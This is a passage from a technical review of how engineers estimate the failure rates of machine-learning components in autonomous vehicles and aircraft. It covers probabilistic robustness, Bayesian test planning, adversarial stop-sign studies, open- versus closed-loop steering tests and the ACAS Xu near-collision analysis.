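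Worst-case evidence is still the right kind against a deliberate attacker. Noise might hit a certain adversarial example once in 10¹⁹ tries, but an attacker searches for it and may find it in seconds. Because the attacker chooses the model's inputs, the operational profile no longer describes them, and the engineer needs to know whether the attacker can produce any input that makes the model fail. The frequency of attacks is a separate quantity that no robustness test can measure. Zhao also lists measures between the worst-case and probabilistic ones, such as the average loss over the worst few percent of disturbances. These would suit an engineer who is concerned about clusters of bad inputs but not about attackers.

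### Results on benchmarks

The table compares the estimated pmi with the ordinary error rate on test data. The first three rows are synthetic problems in which each input is a point in a square, so Dong and colleagues could evaluate every cell.

| Data and model | Error on test data | Estimated pmi |
|---|---|---|
| Points, main example | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Points, sparse data | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Points, dense data | 0.79% | 0.52% |
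| MNIST, ordinary | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| MNIST, hardened | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10, hardened | 16.28% | 9.7% |

Dong and colleagues see the differences between the columns as extra information about robustness, but they could also indicate a problem with the method. If the test data follow the operational profile, as the method assumes, then the test error is already an unbiased estimate of the pmi and the columns should roughly agree, but on sparse data they differ by a factor of ten.

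Unknown labels probably explain much of this. Most cells contain no recorded data, so their correct labels are unknown. The method has the model classify random points from each such cell and treats the majority answer as correct. A model that is wrong throughout an empty cell therefore gets an error rate of zero there. Dong and colleagues concede that this assumption is strong where a model fails across whole regions, and suggest paying people to label such cells. The values in the two columns are closest where the data are densest, which fits this explanation.

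The CIFAR-10 rows show a different problem. The hardened model makes nearly twice as many mistakes on test images as the ordinary model, yet its pmi is less than a third as high. The cells have a radius of 0.1, so the method evaluates both models on images in which every colour value may be off by up to 25 steps out of 255. The hardened model is the better choice for a camera that noisy. With a clean camera, the ordinary model is probably better, and its pmi of 31.5 percent is a poor guide to how it would perform.

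Dong and colleagues also compared their method with direct sampling on CORONET, a decision tree with eleven inputs that helps doctors decide whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19. Their estimate matched the one from 100,000 random samples. This is good evidence that the summation works when a model has few inputs, but both methods relied on the same assumptions about what the inputs would be.

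### The underwater and ground vehicles

The main case study is a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and other equipment in a tank and then docks by itself. A neural network recognises six kinds of object in the vehicle's camera images. A hazard analysis traced how a misclassified object could lead to erratic navigation and then to a collision. A fault tree included this chain among the causes of the vehicle coming too close to an asset.

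Adversarial training lowered the network's pmi, even though its average precision, a detection score with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.917 to 0.854 on test images. But Dong and colleagues had no target to compare the pmi with. They proposed basing one on the safety record of human divers and remote operators, found that the data might not exist, and urged the industry to collect them. They also removed every image that showed more than one kind of object, so the profile leaves out crowded scenes. Their paper includes both a fault tree and the pmi but does not connect them numerically.

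A small wheeled robot called Jackal had to recognise five traffic signs, and adversarial training seems to have done harm. Average precision fell from 0.988 to 0.801, and for one-way signs from 0.990 to 0.520. Dong and colleagues conclude that losing this much ordinary accuracy can outweigh the gain in robustness. A benchmark that measured only robustness would have ranked the adversarially trained network higher.

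Both studies cover only classification. A vehicle must also locate objects, detect them in time and track them, and Dong and colleagues leave the reliability of those functions to later work.

### What goes wrong with larger inputs and changing conditions

The square in the main example had 62,500 cells. Dividing the CIFAR-10 input space into cells of the size used for that dataset would give about 10²¹⁴⁷, too many to test. Dong and colleagues therefore use a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to a few numbers (8 for the vehicle's camera) and rebuilds the image from them. They estimate the operational profile for these compressed codes, then measure the error rate in a random sample of cells around rebuilt images. At 6.74 seconds per cell, testing the 25,000 cells for one CIFAR-10 model takes about two days.

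This makes the calculation possible, but the sample contains only cells around images already collected. Rebuilt images are also cleaner than the originals because the autoencoder drops unusual detail. That may be one reason the MNIST estimate is fifty times lower than the test error.

The noise inside the cells is another simplification. Of the fifteen studies of probabilistic robustness that Zhao reviews, twelve add random noise to the inputs and only two apply changes such as rotation. An engineer worried about low sun or a wet lens would have to model how those conditions vary.

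A wrong operational profile can distort the estimated probability of failure as much as a wrong error rate can. Teams often collect equal amounts of training data per class so that the model learns the rare ones, but such data do not show how often each class occurs in use. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026), the language model GPT-4o scored 90.9 percent on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2 percent on another. A user who draws nine tenths of their questions from the easier set would see 87 percent correct answers, and a user with the reverse mix would see 59 percent. Profiles also drift as seasons, routes and customers change. Dong and colleagues suggest re-estimating the profile from live data and watching for sudden changes. This works for the inputs because tracking how often they occur requires no labels.

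The engineer also has to carry the uncertainty in all these estimates through to the final figure. The method adds up the variances of the cells as if their estimation errors were independent, an assumption that Dong and colleagues admit is hard to justify. For images, they count only the uncertainty from sampling cells and ignore any error in the profile or the cell estimates.

Their confidence limits also seem to contain a mistake. For the main example they report a pmi of 0.004891 with a variance of 0.000004, and an upper limit of 0.004899. Their formula adds 1.96 standard deviations, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance, or 0.002, so the limit should be about 0.009, nearly twice the estimate. The formula gives the printed limit only if they left out the square root, or if the variance column actually contains standard deviations.

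### Counting failures by situation

Engineers can also use cells that are much larger and easier to recognise. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides the operational design domain into situations, such as fog at dawn or rain at night, and keeps a separate tally of successes and failures for each. The component can run in shadow mode, processing live data while its outputs control nothing. If the situation is uncertain, the method splits the observation among the possible situations. For example, with 80 percent belief in fog and 20 percent in rain, a miss counts as 0.8 of a failure in fog and 0.2 in rain.

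They tried this on an object detector, using the validation images of BDD100K, a public set of driving scenes. They counted each person in an image as one trial.

| Situation | Detected | Missed | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 |

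The last estimate adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real counts, giving 6 out of 24, so that even a tiny sample cannot produce a recall of exactly 0 or 1. With so few cases, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.44. The detector encountered only one truck on a foggy night and missed it, so the estimate for that condition is 0.33, with a warning that it is based on almost no data.

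The pooled figure hides the result for fog because the 22 people in fog, out of 24,650, barely affect the average. Weighting the situations by how often they occur doesn't change this. Herd and colleagues took the weights from the same images, so they got the same overall recall of 0.653, but with about 21 times as much stated uncertainty. Separate results for each situation are more useful because they can lead a team to collect more foggy images or to forbid driving in fog at dawn.

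The old problems remain within each situation. Herd and colleagues treat every person as an independent trial with the same chance of detection, and acknowledge that misses may cluster, for instance among people in dark clothes at night. A missed pedestrian in front of the car counts the same as one far away behind a van. Three conditions with two values each make 8 situations, but twenty make more than a million, most of which have no data. Old observations count as much as new ones, so the tally is slow to reflect any drift in the detector's performance. Conditions that nobody thought to list, such as the fog missing from Sahu and Carlan's railway labels, have no separate count.

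### How much testing a small probability needs

All these methods face a statistical limit when the target failure rate is small. If a system fails each independent trial with probability p, the chance that it passes n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e⁻ᵖⁿ when p is small. This chance falls to 5 percent when pn equals the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. A team that wants 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below p therefore needs about 3/p trials without a failure.

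For p = 10⁻⁴, that is 30,000 trials, which many teams could run. For 10⁻⁹ per hour, it is the three billion hours mentioned at the start. One failure during the test raises the requirement from 3/p to about 4.7/p.

The tiny probabilities from Dong and colleagues' cells do not get around this rule, because they come from a different kind of trial. A computer can disturb a stored image billions of times and score each copy against the label of the original. It can run this many trials because the engineer has assumed which disturbances occur and what the right answer is, both of which a real-world trial would test. If either assumption has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being badly wrong, an estimate of 10⁻¹⁹ offers no more assurance than one of 10⁻⁶.

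### Counting evidence from before the test

The 3/p rule leaves out everything the team knew before the test. Bayesian statistics can include that knowledge as a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate. But nobody can justify a complete prior for a new machine, and when a test produces no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior's exact shape.

*Conservative Bayesian inference* needs much less input from the assessor. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, mainly require the assessor to state a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious goal g. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence after the test.

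For a test without failures, the most pessimistic prior has only two points. It puts the probability θ exactly at g, the worst rate that still meets the goal, and the remaining 1 − θ just above p, where an unacceptable system is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. After n trials without a failure, the confidence that the rate is at most p is

θ(1 − g)ⁿ / [θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Setting this to 0.95 and solving for n gives approximately ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − g).

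Zhao and colleagues apply this to the death rate of human drivers in the United States, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. Under the 3/p rule, showing that a self-driving car is at least that safe takes 275 million miles without a death. An assessor who is already 90 percent confident that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver needs only 69 million. One who is 10 percent confident needs 476 million, which is more than the 3/p rule requires. By the formula, the two methods require the same mileage when prior confidence is about one half.

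At a prior confidence of 95 percent, the formula requires no driving, because the assessor was already 95 percent sure of something much stronger than the claim. The saving in test miles is therefore only as sound as the reasons for the prior. No amount of driving can support a claim stricter than g.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) discusses where such confidence could come from. Its best candidate is a simple safety subsystem that brings the car to a safe stop. The subsystem uses no machine learning, and engineers can verify it by conventional means. An assessor could look at how many similar subsystems, verified to the same standard, later turned out to be free of dangerous faults. Simulated driving without failures could add to the assessor's confidence.

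Robustness measurements could also inform the prior, and Dong and colleagues present their pmi partly for that purpose. But the estimated pmi values for their image models range from about 2 in 10,000 to 3 in 10, while the goal in the driving example is about 1 death in 10 billion miles. The pmi can therefore support such a goal only together with evidence about how rarely a misclassification leads to a death.

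The method is more practical when targets are more modest. Pai's component is allowed to fail to report one sign in 5,000, and showing directly that it meets this target takes about 15,000 approaches without a missed sign. An assessor who was 90 percent confident before testing that the rate was ten times lower would need about 4,200.

The calculation also assumes that the failure rate stays constant and that trials are independent. An update can change the failure rate, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that the tests must use the same version of the software as the claim. A team that retrains its network every month would therefore have to restart its tests each time, unless it can argue that the new version is no worse. Zhao, Salako and colleagues extend the method to such arguments, and to a car that moves to easier roads, but the assessor must then also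 justify a belief about how the old and new failure rates are related.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that if an assessor allows for some chance that trials are correlated, confidence rises with each failure-free trial at first but eventually falls, because a very long run without failures starts to look like a long spell of easy conditions. A few scattered failures can let confidence grow again, presumably because they are evidence against such a spell.

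### When the log leaves out the type of failure

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that the method can also mislead when the records lack detail. They consider a monitor that either allows a car's planned movement or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a danger, but many logs record only that a failure occurred, not which kind.

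In their example, the assessor starts out 90 percent confident that the monitor fails on no more than about 1 decision in 10 billion. Until a failure occurs, it makes no difference whether the log records the type. If the monitor fails once in about 9×10¹¹ decisions, regaining 95 percent confidence takes on the order of 10¹⁰ further decisions without failure when the log omits the type. When the log includes it, the conservative answer is about 10¹³, a thousand times more.

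The larger figure also depends on the assessor having evidence that neither kind of failure can be rarer than 10⁻¹⁵. Without that evidence, confidence drops to zero and stays there, because the most sceptical assessor can suppose that a good monitor practically never misses a danger, so a single miss shows that this monitor isn't a good one. With a log that doesn't distinguish the types of failure, the calculation misses this possibility and gives an optimistic answer, even though it is designed to be conservative. Salako and Muhammad recommend working through every combination of failure types that the log allows and using the lowest confidence. The same caution applies to their earlier results in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), which give the worst-case probability that software will run without failure for a given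 future period.

Recording the type of failure is hard because a monitor that brakes changes what happens next. Nobody can tell from the log whether there would have been a crash without the braking, so somebody has to reconstruct the event in a simulation, which can also be wrong.

The rates in this study are also per decision, and Salako and Muhammad do not convert them to rates per mile or hazards per hour. To meet a target of 10⁻⁹ hazards per hour, a monitor that makes ten decisions a second could fail only about 3 times in 10¹⁴ decisions if every failure were dangerous. If only one failure in a million led to harm, it could fail about 3 times in 10⁸ decisions. A team could demonstrate that rate with 100 million decisions without a failure, which would take one car about four months of continuous running.

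## Studies that measured both the model and the whole system

The figure of one harmful failure in a million was hypothetical. To measure the actual rate, a team has to test the same model both by itself and inside the machine it controls, and most researchers test it only by itself.

*SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), by Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), surveyed 53 papers from 2017 to 2021 on attacking or defending the AI in self-driving cars. Some papers cover more than one component, so the survey has 63 entries. In 47 of them (74.6 percent), the researchers tested only the component. For camera-based object detection, the most studied component, only 7.4 percent of entries included a test of the whole vehicle. In contrast, researchers tested the whole system in 100 percent of attack studies on drones and 94 percent of those on speech recognition. Shen and colleagues attribute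 much of the difference to cost, since a suitably equipped car costs around $250,000 and most attacks on self-driving cars aim to make the car crash.

A later search also found few such studies. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) started from 9,748 search results and kept 21 papers that were highly relevant to attacks on the whole vehicle. Most of the other results were probably off topic, so the proportion kept doesn't measure how rare such studies are within the field.

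### Altered stop signs

Researchers have designed printed patterns that make a neural network miss a stop sign, and have usually scored them by the share of images in which the network fails. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) tested whether these patterns would also make a car drive past the stop line.

They printed full-size signs with three published patterns and filmed them from the road with a phone, at distances from 45 metres down to 4. They ran the video through three versions of YOLO, a fast detector common in driving research, and through the slower Faster R-CNN. For each of nine distance ranges, they worked out the share of frames in which each detector found the sign, using at least 400 frames each time.

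They then used these rates in a driving simulator. The simulator supplied the sign's correct position in every frame, and the team's software deleted it at random, as often as the real detector had missed the sign at that distance. The remaining detections went to a tracker, which links detections of the same object from frame to frame, then to a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving software, and finally to a controller that operated the brakes. The team ran each of five pairings of pattern and detector ten times at each of three speeds, 25, 30 and 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h).

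In the worst pairing, the detector missed the sign in an average of 71.2 percent of frames across the nine distance ranges. The average over the five pairings was about 45 percent. Wang and colleagues recorded no violations in any of the five pairings.

The detection rates by distance explain most of this. The table gives them for three of the pairings, in percent of frames.

| Distance to sign | YOLO v2, plain sign | YOLO v2, altered | YOLO v3, plain sign | YOLO v3, altered | YOLO v5, plain sign | YOLO v5, altered |
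|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–45 m | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 35–40 m | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 25.3 | 0 |
| 30–35 m | 0 | 0 | 6.7 | 0 | 52.3 | 3.9 |
| 25–30 m | 0 | 0 | 11.8 | 0 | 89.4 | 48.4 |
| 20–25 m | 0 | 0.1 | 80.1 | 38.2 | 98.7 | 88.2 |
| 15–20 m | 31.3 | 34.6 | 100 | 90.4 | 100 | 99.7 |
| 10–15 m | 71.3 | 76.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5–10 m | 100 | 90.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4–5 m | 100 | 58.2 | 100 | 93.7 | 100 | 91.2 |
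| Average missed | 66.4 | 71.2 | 44.5 | 53.1 | 26.0 | 41.0 |

At 30 mph the simulated car needs about 15 metres to stop, so the tracker must have confirmed the sign before the car gets that close. Between 20 and 15 metres from the sign, YOLO v3 still detects the altered sign in 90.4 percent of frames. At 35 mph the stopping distance is about 20 metres, and between 25 and 20 metres YOLO v5 detects it in 88.2 percent. Once the tracker has confirmed a sign, it keeps tracking it through a few missed frames. Misses farther away don't matter because the car doesn't have to brake yet, and misses closer in matter little because it is already braking.

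The last row shows a second reason, unrelated to tracking or braking. YOLO v2 missed the plain sign in 66.4 percent of frames because it cannot detect any stop sign beyond 20 metres. The altered sign raised the miss rate by less than five percentage points, and between 10 and 20 metres the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the plain one. Across all five pairings, the patterns added between 5 and 15 points. The 71 percent figure for the model therefore mostly reflects an old detector's limited range, and its contrast with zero at the system level is less dramatic than it looks.

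### How much the zero proves

Ten runs without a violation rule out only violation rates above 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Pooling the 30 runs at the three speeds lowers this limit to 9.5 percent, if the rate is the same at each speed. The safety targets in the earlier sections are several orders of magnitude lower.

Some of the runs may also be uninformative. At 35 mph the car must brake 20 metres before the line, and YOLO v2 detects nothing beyond that distance, so a car that relied on it should run plain signs as well. But the main results list no violations in that case. A later set of results, limited to cases where the car obeyed the plain sign, leaves out YOLO v2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLO v3 at 35 mph. If the car did run plain signs in the omitted cases, the only evidence left for the 71 percent pairing is ten runs at 25 mph.

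The simulation also deleted detections independently of one another, the same assumption that caused major problems in Pai's derivation. Apollo's tracker drops an object after six missed frames in a row. If YOLO v3 misses 9.6 percent of frames independently, the chance of six misses in a row is less than one in a million, so the tracker would almost never lose the sign. Wang and colleagues had the recordings and could have replayed the actual order of hits and misses.

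The result also depends on how hard the car brakes. A further test at 35 mph with YOLO v5 used three tracker settings and two braking strengths. When the car braked at 6 metres per second squared, the published pattern still caused no violations. When it braked at 3.4, which is closer to comfortable driving, the car ran the sign in up to half of the runs. Across all six combinations, the average violation rate was 18 percent. A car braking that gently needs about 36 metres to stop, and at that distance YOLO v5 detected even the plain sign in only a quarter of frames. The gentle-braking results don't include a plain sign for comparison, so the pattern may not have caused all of these violations.

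Other attacks affected the whole system without being redesigned. A published T-shirt pattern that hides pedestrians led to collisions in about 47 percent of simulated runs, averaged over three detectors and three speeds. With YOLO v3, the rate rose from zero at 25 mph to 80 percent at 35 mph. The abstract's claim that none of the representative earlier attacks had any effect on the system holds only for stop signs under the main settings.

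Wang and colleagues also designed new stop-sign patterns that take the whole system into account, and these raised the violation rate by around 70 percentage points on average. With the new pattern, YOLO v5 missed the sign in 62.3 percent of frames, and the car ran the sign in eight of ten runs at 30 mph and in all ten at 35 mph. YOLO v2 missed the sign more often with the old pattern, in 71.2 percent of frames, but that case was harmless, so ranking the two cases by miss rate would put them in the wrong order.

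Shen and colleagues, from the same research group, had already seen this pattern in a smaller test of three published stop-sign attacks. They ran the attacks in 45 combinations of speed (10 to 30 mph), weather and lighting. In at least some scenarios, each attack hid the sign in nearly every frame of its best 50-frame stretch. Two never caused a violation, and the third did so only at 10 mph, where the car approaches slowly enough for the tracker to drop the sign. For one of the attacks, they also compared the simulator with 20 real drives. The detector's real and simulated results had an average correlation of 0.75, which is good enough for comparing attacks but not for estimating a small probability.

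Neither study involved a real car driving itself. Both used a camera as the only sensor for the sign, so they cannot show how much a second sensor would have helped.

### Steering networks in open and closed loop

To stop at a stop sign, a vehicle needs only a short run of correct detections before the braking point. Steering tolerates fewer errors because the network must give a usable output in every frame, and each output affects the next image.

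Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, compared open-loop and closed-loop tests of three networks that turn a camera image directly into a steering angle. The networks, Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, came from a public competition by the online school Udacity, and their developers had trained them on 33,808 images from a real drive. The team described driving scenes by 32 attributes, such as road shape, weather and speed, and generated 90 scenarios that together cover every pair of attribute values.

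In the open-loop test, the simulator produced images of a car following the road correctly, and the team compared each network's steering angle with the right one. A network passed a scenario if its average error was below 2.5 degrees. In the closed-loop test, the network steered the simulated car, and it passed if the car stayed within about one metre of the lane centre throughout.

| Network | Passed both | Failed only in closed loop | Failed only in open loop | Failed both |
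|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

The tests disagreed in 46, 63 and 60 percent of the scenarios, nearly always because the open-loop test missed a closed-loop violation. It missed 150 of the 224 violations, while 74 of the 76 large open-loop errors led to a violation. The two exceptions were borderline, and Ul Haq and colleagues found that the car would have drifted farther on a longer road. Their earlier paper, *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), reached the same conclusion with two of the networks.

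They attribute the missed violations to accumulating errors. In one scenario, the network was never more than one degree off in the open-loop test, but in the closed loop the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the lane centre. A small error moves the car slightly to one side, so the next image shows the road from there, and the network may not correct for it. The open-loop images never show this off-centre view because they all come from a car that is driving properly. An earlier study by Codevilla and colleagues also found only a weak link between the two kinds of test, but strengthened it by adding images from cameras angled to the left and right.

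The result of 74 out of 76 is weaker evidence that a failed open-loop test predicts a violation than it seems, because the networks committed a violation in 83 percent of all scenarios. At that rate, 76 scenarios picked at random would have included about 63 with violations. The violation rate was 97 percent in scenarios where the networks failed the open-loop test and 77 percent where they passed, so a pass was almost worthless as evidence of safety.

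These percentages might be quite different for better networks. The three networks had learned from real footage in sunshine, but the scenarios included simulated rain, snow and fog. Ul Haq and colleagues checked whether simulated images were a fair substitute for real ones by matching 92 simulated sequences with real ones that had similar steering. The average error on the simulated and real sequences differed by less than 2.5 degrees in about 96 percent of pairs for Autumn and Komanda, but in only 66 percent for Chauffeur. That tolerance is generous, because 2.5 degrees is the difference between a perfect score and a fail.

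The open-loop error limit may also be too lenient. Ul Haq and colleagues chose 2.5 degrees because an error of that size would carry a car one metre sideways in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h. That is correct for a car travelling in a straight line at 2.5 degrees to its lane. But a car whose front wheels point 2.5 degrees too far to one side keeps turning, and one of ordinary length would be about four metres off after 2.7 seconds. If the networks' output is the angle of the front wheels, a stricter limit would have caught more of the violations. Ul Haq and colleagues report that halving the limit changes the counts, but the open-loop results are still more optimistic than the closed-loop ones. The correlation between the average error and the largest drift, which doesn't depend on the limit, was below 0.5 for all three networks.

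Closed-loop tests take up to half an hour per scenario, so the researchers looked for conditions in which testing the model alone could replace them. They ran more than 700 scenarios, which took about 350 hours, and used a rule-learning program to find attributes that predicted when the two tests would agree. The best rule for agreement was right 71 percent of the time, and it applied only to Chauffeur on straight roads with pavement alongside. On curved roads, the two tests disagreed 95 percent of the time for Autumn but agreed slightly more often than not for Chauffeur. The rules for Komanda, a third network, involved rain and buildings. A rule learned from one network therefore does not justify skipping closed-loop tests on another.

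Ul Haq and colleagues allow one exception, for networks that only warn the driver. Such a network's output doesn't move the car, so errors cannot build up through the steering and an open-loop test should be enough. Pai's no-entry alert is close to this case, at least until the pilot reacts to it.

### Collision avoidance with ACAS Xu

Both car studies relied on sampling, so they could have missed rare failures. Researchers can search every case for small networks, and have done so most often with ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft which way to turn when another aircraft comes near. Its designers calculated the best advice for every situation and stored it in a very large table. To save memory, they then trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in about a thousandth of the space.

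Each network has six layers of 50 neurons. The inputs include the distance and direction of the other aircraft (the intruder), its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The output is one of five commands: do nothing, or turn left or right at either 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. The system gives a new command every second and picks the network according to the previous command and the time left until the two aircraft are at the same height.

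These networks became a standard test for verification tools, which usually prove *open-loop properties* of them, for example, that the network commands a turn if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. An open-loop property describes a single run of the network. The proof covers every input in the stated range, which sampling cannot do, but it does not account for how fast the aircraft turns or what the network commands a second later. Two aircraft can therefore collide even though the network satisfies the property at every step.

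In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove that the aircraft never have a near collision, which they defined as a horizontal distance under 500 feet (about 150 metres) with no vertical separation. Their assumptions all favoured the system, so a failure could not be blamed on difficult conditions. They assumed that the sensors were perfect, the aircraft obeyed every command instantly, both aircraft kept a constant speed, and the intruder flew in a straight line.

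They worked backwards from the collision:

1. They divided all possible near-collision states into 1,267,200 small groups by position, speed, heading and previous command.
2. For each group, they calculated exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. They ran the networks on those earlier states and kept only the ones in which the system would really have given the command that led to the near collision.
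4. They repeated this second by second until no earlier states were left or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet (18.5 km) apart, where the system is not yet active.

If every group runs out of earlier states, no route leads to a near collision. If a group reaches 18.5 km, its steps in forward order form a complete flight that begins normally and ends in a near collision.

To keep the number of cases finite, Bak and Tran rounded the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks. They could then run the networks on each grid point instead of reasoning about their layers, so the method works for networks of any size as long as they have few inputs. However, a proof covers only the system with rounding. Whenever the search found an unsafe flight, they replayed it on the original networks without rounding. If the aircraft stayed apart in the replay,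 they made the grid finer and searched again.

The attempted proof failed within about a minute, revealing near collisions that also occurred in the original system. In one, the system commands a turn as soon as a fast intruder comes within range, but its own aircraft is too slow to get clear. This near collision occurs even though the network satisfies the usual kind of property.

In another, more worrying case, the intruder is coming from behind and the aircraft is already moving out of its path when the system commands a turn that takes the aircraft back into it. Without the system, the two would have passed safely. Designers commonly judge such systems by comparing the number of near collisions in simulation with and without the system. Bak and Tran point out that a system can do well on that measure and still cause near collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

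In a third case, the command flips from a gentle left turn to a hard right a few seconds before the near collision. At that moment the intruder passes directly behind the aircraft, and the angle that tells the network its direction jumps from −180 to +180 degrees. This input moves from one end of its range to the other, although the physical situation has hardly changed. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause. A test of local robustness would probably not reveal the problem.

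They proved the system with rounding safe for part of the operating range. If the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (at least about 1,100 km/h, faster than an airliner cruises), the system is safe against intruders of any speed in their range. At 964 feet per second, they found another near collision in the original system. The proof also succeeded, in about a minute, with the two speeds fixed at 200 and 185 feet per second. An earlier team had proved a simpler version of the system safe at those same speeds, but a proof at one pair of speeds covers very little of the operating range.

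### Unsafe cases and how often they occur

Bak and Tran also checked whether ordinary simulation would have found the unsafe flights. They ran batches of 1.5 million random encounters, the number an earlier team had used to assess the networks. When both aircraft were at the same height, a batch contained 17 near collisions on average, or about one in 88,000 encounters. When the height difference was changing, the average was 0.07 per batch, or about one in 21 million. A team that ran one such batch would most likely see no near collisions, and could then use the 3/p rule to claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate was below two in a million. The claim would be true, but the team would not know that the unsafe flights existed.

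The random encounters also revealed only part of the problem. In all the equal-height near collisions they produced, the aircraft was flying at 452 feet per second or less, but the backward search found one at 882 feet per second. An engineer who saw only these encounters might have concluded that the fault was limited to slow aircraft.

The search shows that an unsafe flight exists, but not how often one would happen in real airspace. The simulated rates don't show this either, because Bak and Tran drew speeds and directions uniformly across the whole range instead of from an operational profile. The earlier team drew its encounters from recorded manoeuvres, included sensor errors, and estimated the chance of a near collision at about 1 in 10,000. That figure doesn't show whether the sensors or the networks caused the near collisions. Engineers need the rate for a fault tree, but a designer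 who wants to remove the fault needs an example of it, which the search provides.

The findings apply to an early prototype, as the paper's title indicates. Bak and Tran also checked the distance between the aircraft only once a second. At high closing speeds an aircraft can pass through the danger zone between checks, so the proofs would need an extra margin before anyone could rely on them. The gaps between checks don't cast doubt on the near collisions.

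### Why the model's score misleads in both directions

No fixed safety factor can correct model-level results for use at the system level, because they can either overstate or understate the risk. Entering the altered signs' 71 percent miss rate in a fault tree as the chance of running a stop sign would have been far too pessimistic. An engineer who accepted the steering networks because their average error was under 2.5 degrees would have badly underestimated the danger, since the car left the safe part of the lane in 77 percent of those scenarios. A correct proof that ACAS Xu turns away from an approaching intruder would not have revealed the near collisions.

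The direction of the effect seems to depend on how each system uses the model's output. The tracker needs the sign in only a few frames and can then keep tracking it through the gaps, so the system tolerates scattered misses. The steering networks' errors add up because nothing in the test car compared its position with the lane and corrected it. Collision avoidance depends on a sequence of commands, each of which may be reasonable by itself. An engineer can often tell from the design which of these applies before running any test. The size of the effect is much harder to predict, as the change from hard to gentle braking shows.

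*Sensor Data Validation and Driving Safety in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zhang, 2022) reports a similar result for other detectors. Zhang attacked two networks that locate objects in three dimensions from a pair of cameras, and measured both their precision and how safely the car drove. The effect on precision was "decoupled" from the effect on driving safety, so the detector that lost more precision was not reliably the more dangerous one to drive with.

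Part of the problem is that standard detection scores treat all errors equally. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* proposes instead to estimate, for each error in a recording, how hard the car would have to brake or steer to avoid a collision.

A score designed around driving may do better. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) uses a measure of whether the detector's box fully covers the real object as seen from the car. If the box is too small or too far away, the car could drive into the part left uncovered, whereas a slightly oversized box only makes the car cautious. A combination of this measure and a standard detection score correlated strongly with the collision rate in closed-loop simulation. Training a model to avoid leaving parts of objects uncovered also reduced collisions when the model was part of an end-to-end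 driving network.

This is the best evidence so far that a test of the model can predict how the system behaves, though it comes from the group that invented the measure. It is compatible with the other studies because they used general-purpose scores. A strong correlation would let a team choose the safer of two detectors. To enter a number in a fault tree, the team would also need to know the collision rate for each score and whether the relation holds with a different planner or brakes.

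### Tests on hardware and commercial cars

Nearly all of these results come from simulators. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, cite the stop-sign result of Wang and colleagues as a reason to test on real hardware. They used two small research vehicles that follow a track at 1 to 2 metres per second, steered by a neural network with a single camera. In 13-second runs, they tried five kinds of attack, from altered pixels to false lane markings projected onto the floor.

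False lane markings made the vehicle steer far off its normal course without slowing its computer. An attack that altered pixels in many small steps also disturbed the steering, and it took so much computing time that the frame rate dropped. A simulation that ignores computing time would not show that drop. Nguyen and colleagues measured steering deviation and delay, but not crashes or departures from the track. For most of the attacks, they assumed that the attacker had already broken into the vehicle's software. Their experiment therefore confirms that disturbed inputs affect the vehicle's steering, but it doesn't test whether a complete driving system would have compensated for them.

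*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful adversarial attack on a commercial car's sign-recognition system. Without access to the system's internals, the researchers consistently fooled it in real driving with printed speed-limit signs. This showed that such attacks were possible on one commercial system, but not how many other cars they would work on.

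*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports the first large-scale test of published attacks on commercial systems. The attacks worked much less often than the researchers had expected. The researchers attribute this partly to a design feature that the academic detectors lack. Once a commercial system detects a sign, it stores the sign's type and position until the car has finished reacting to it.

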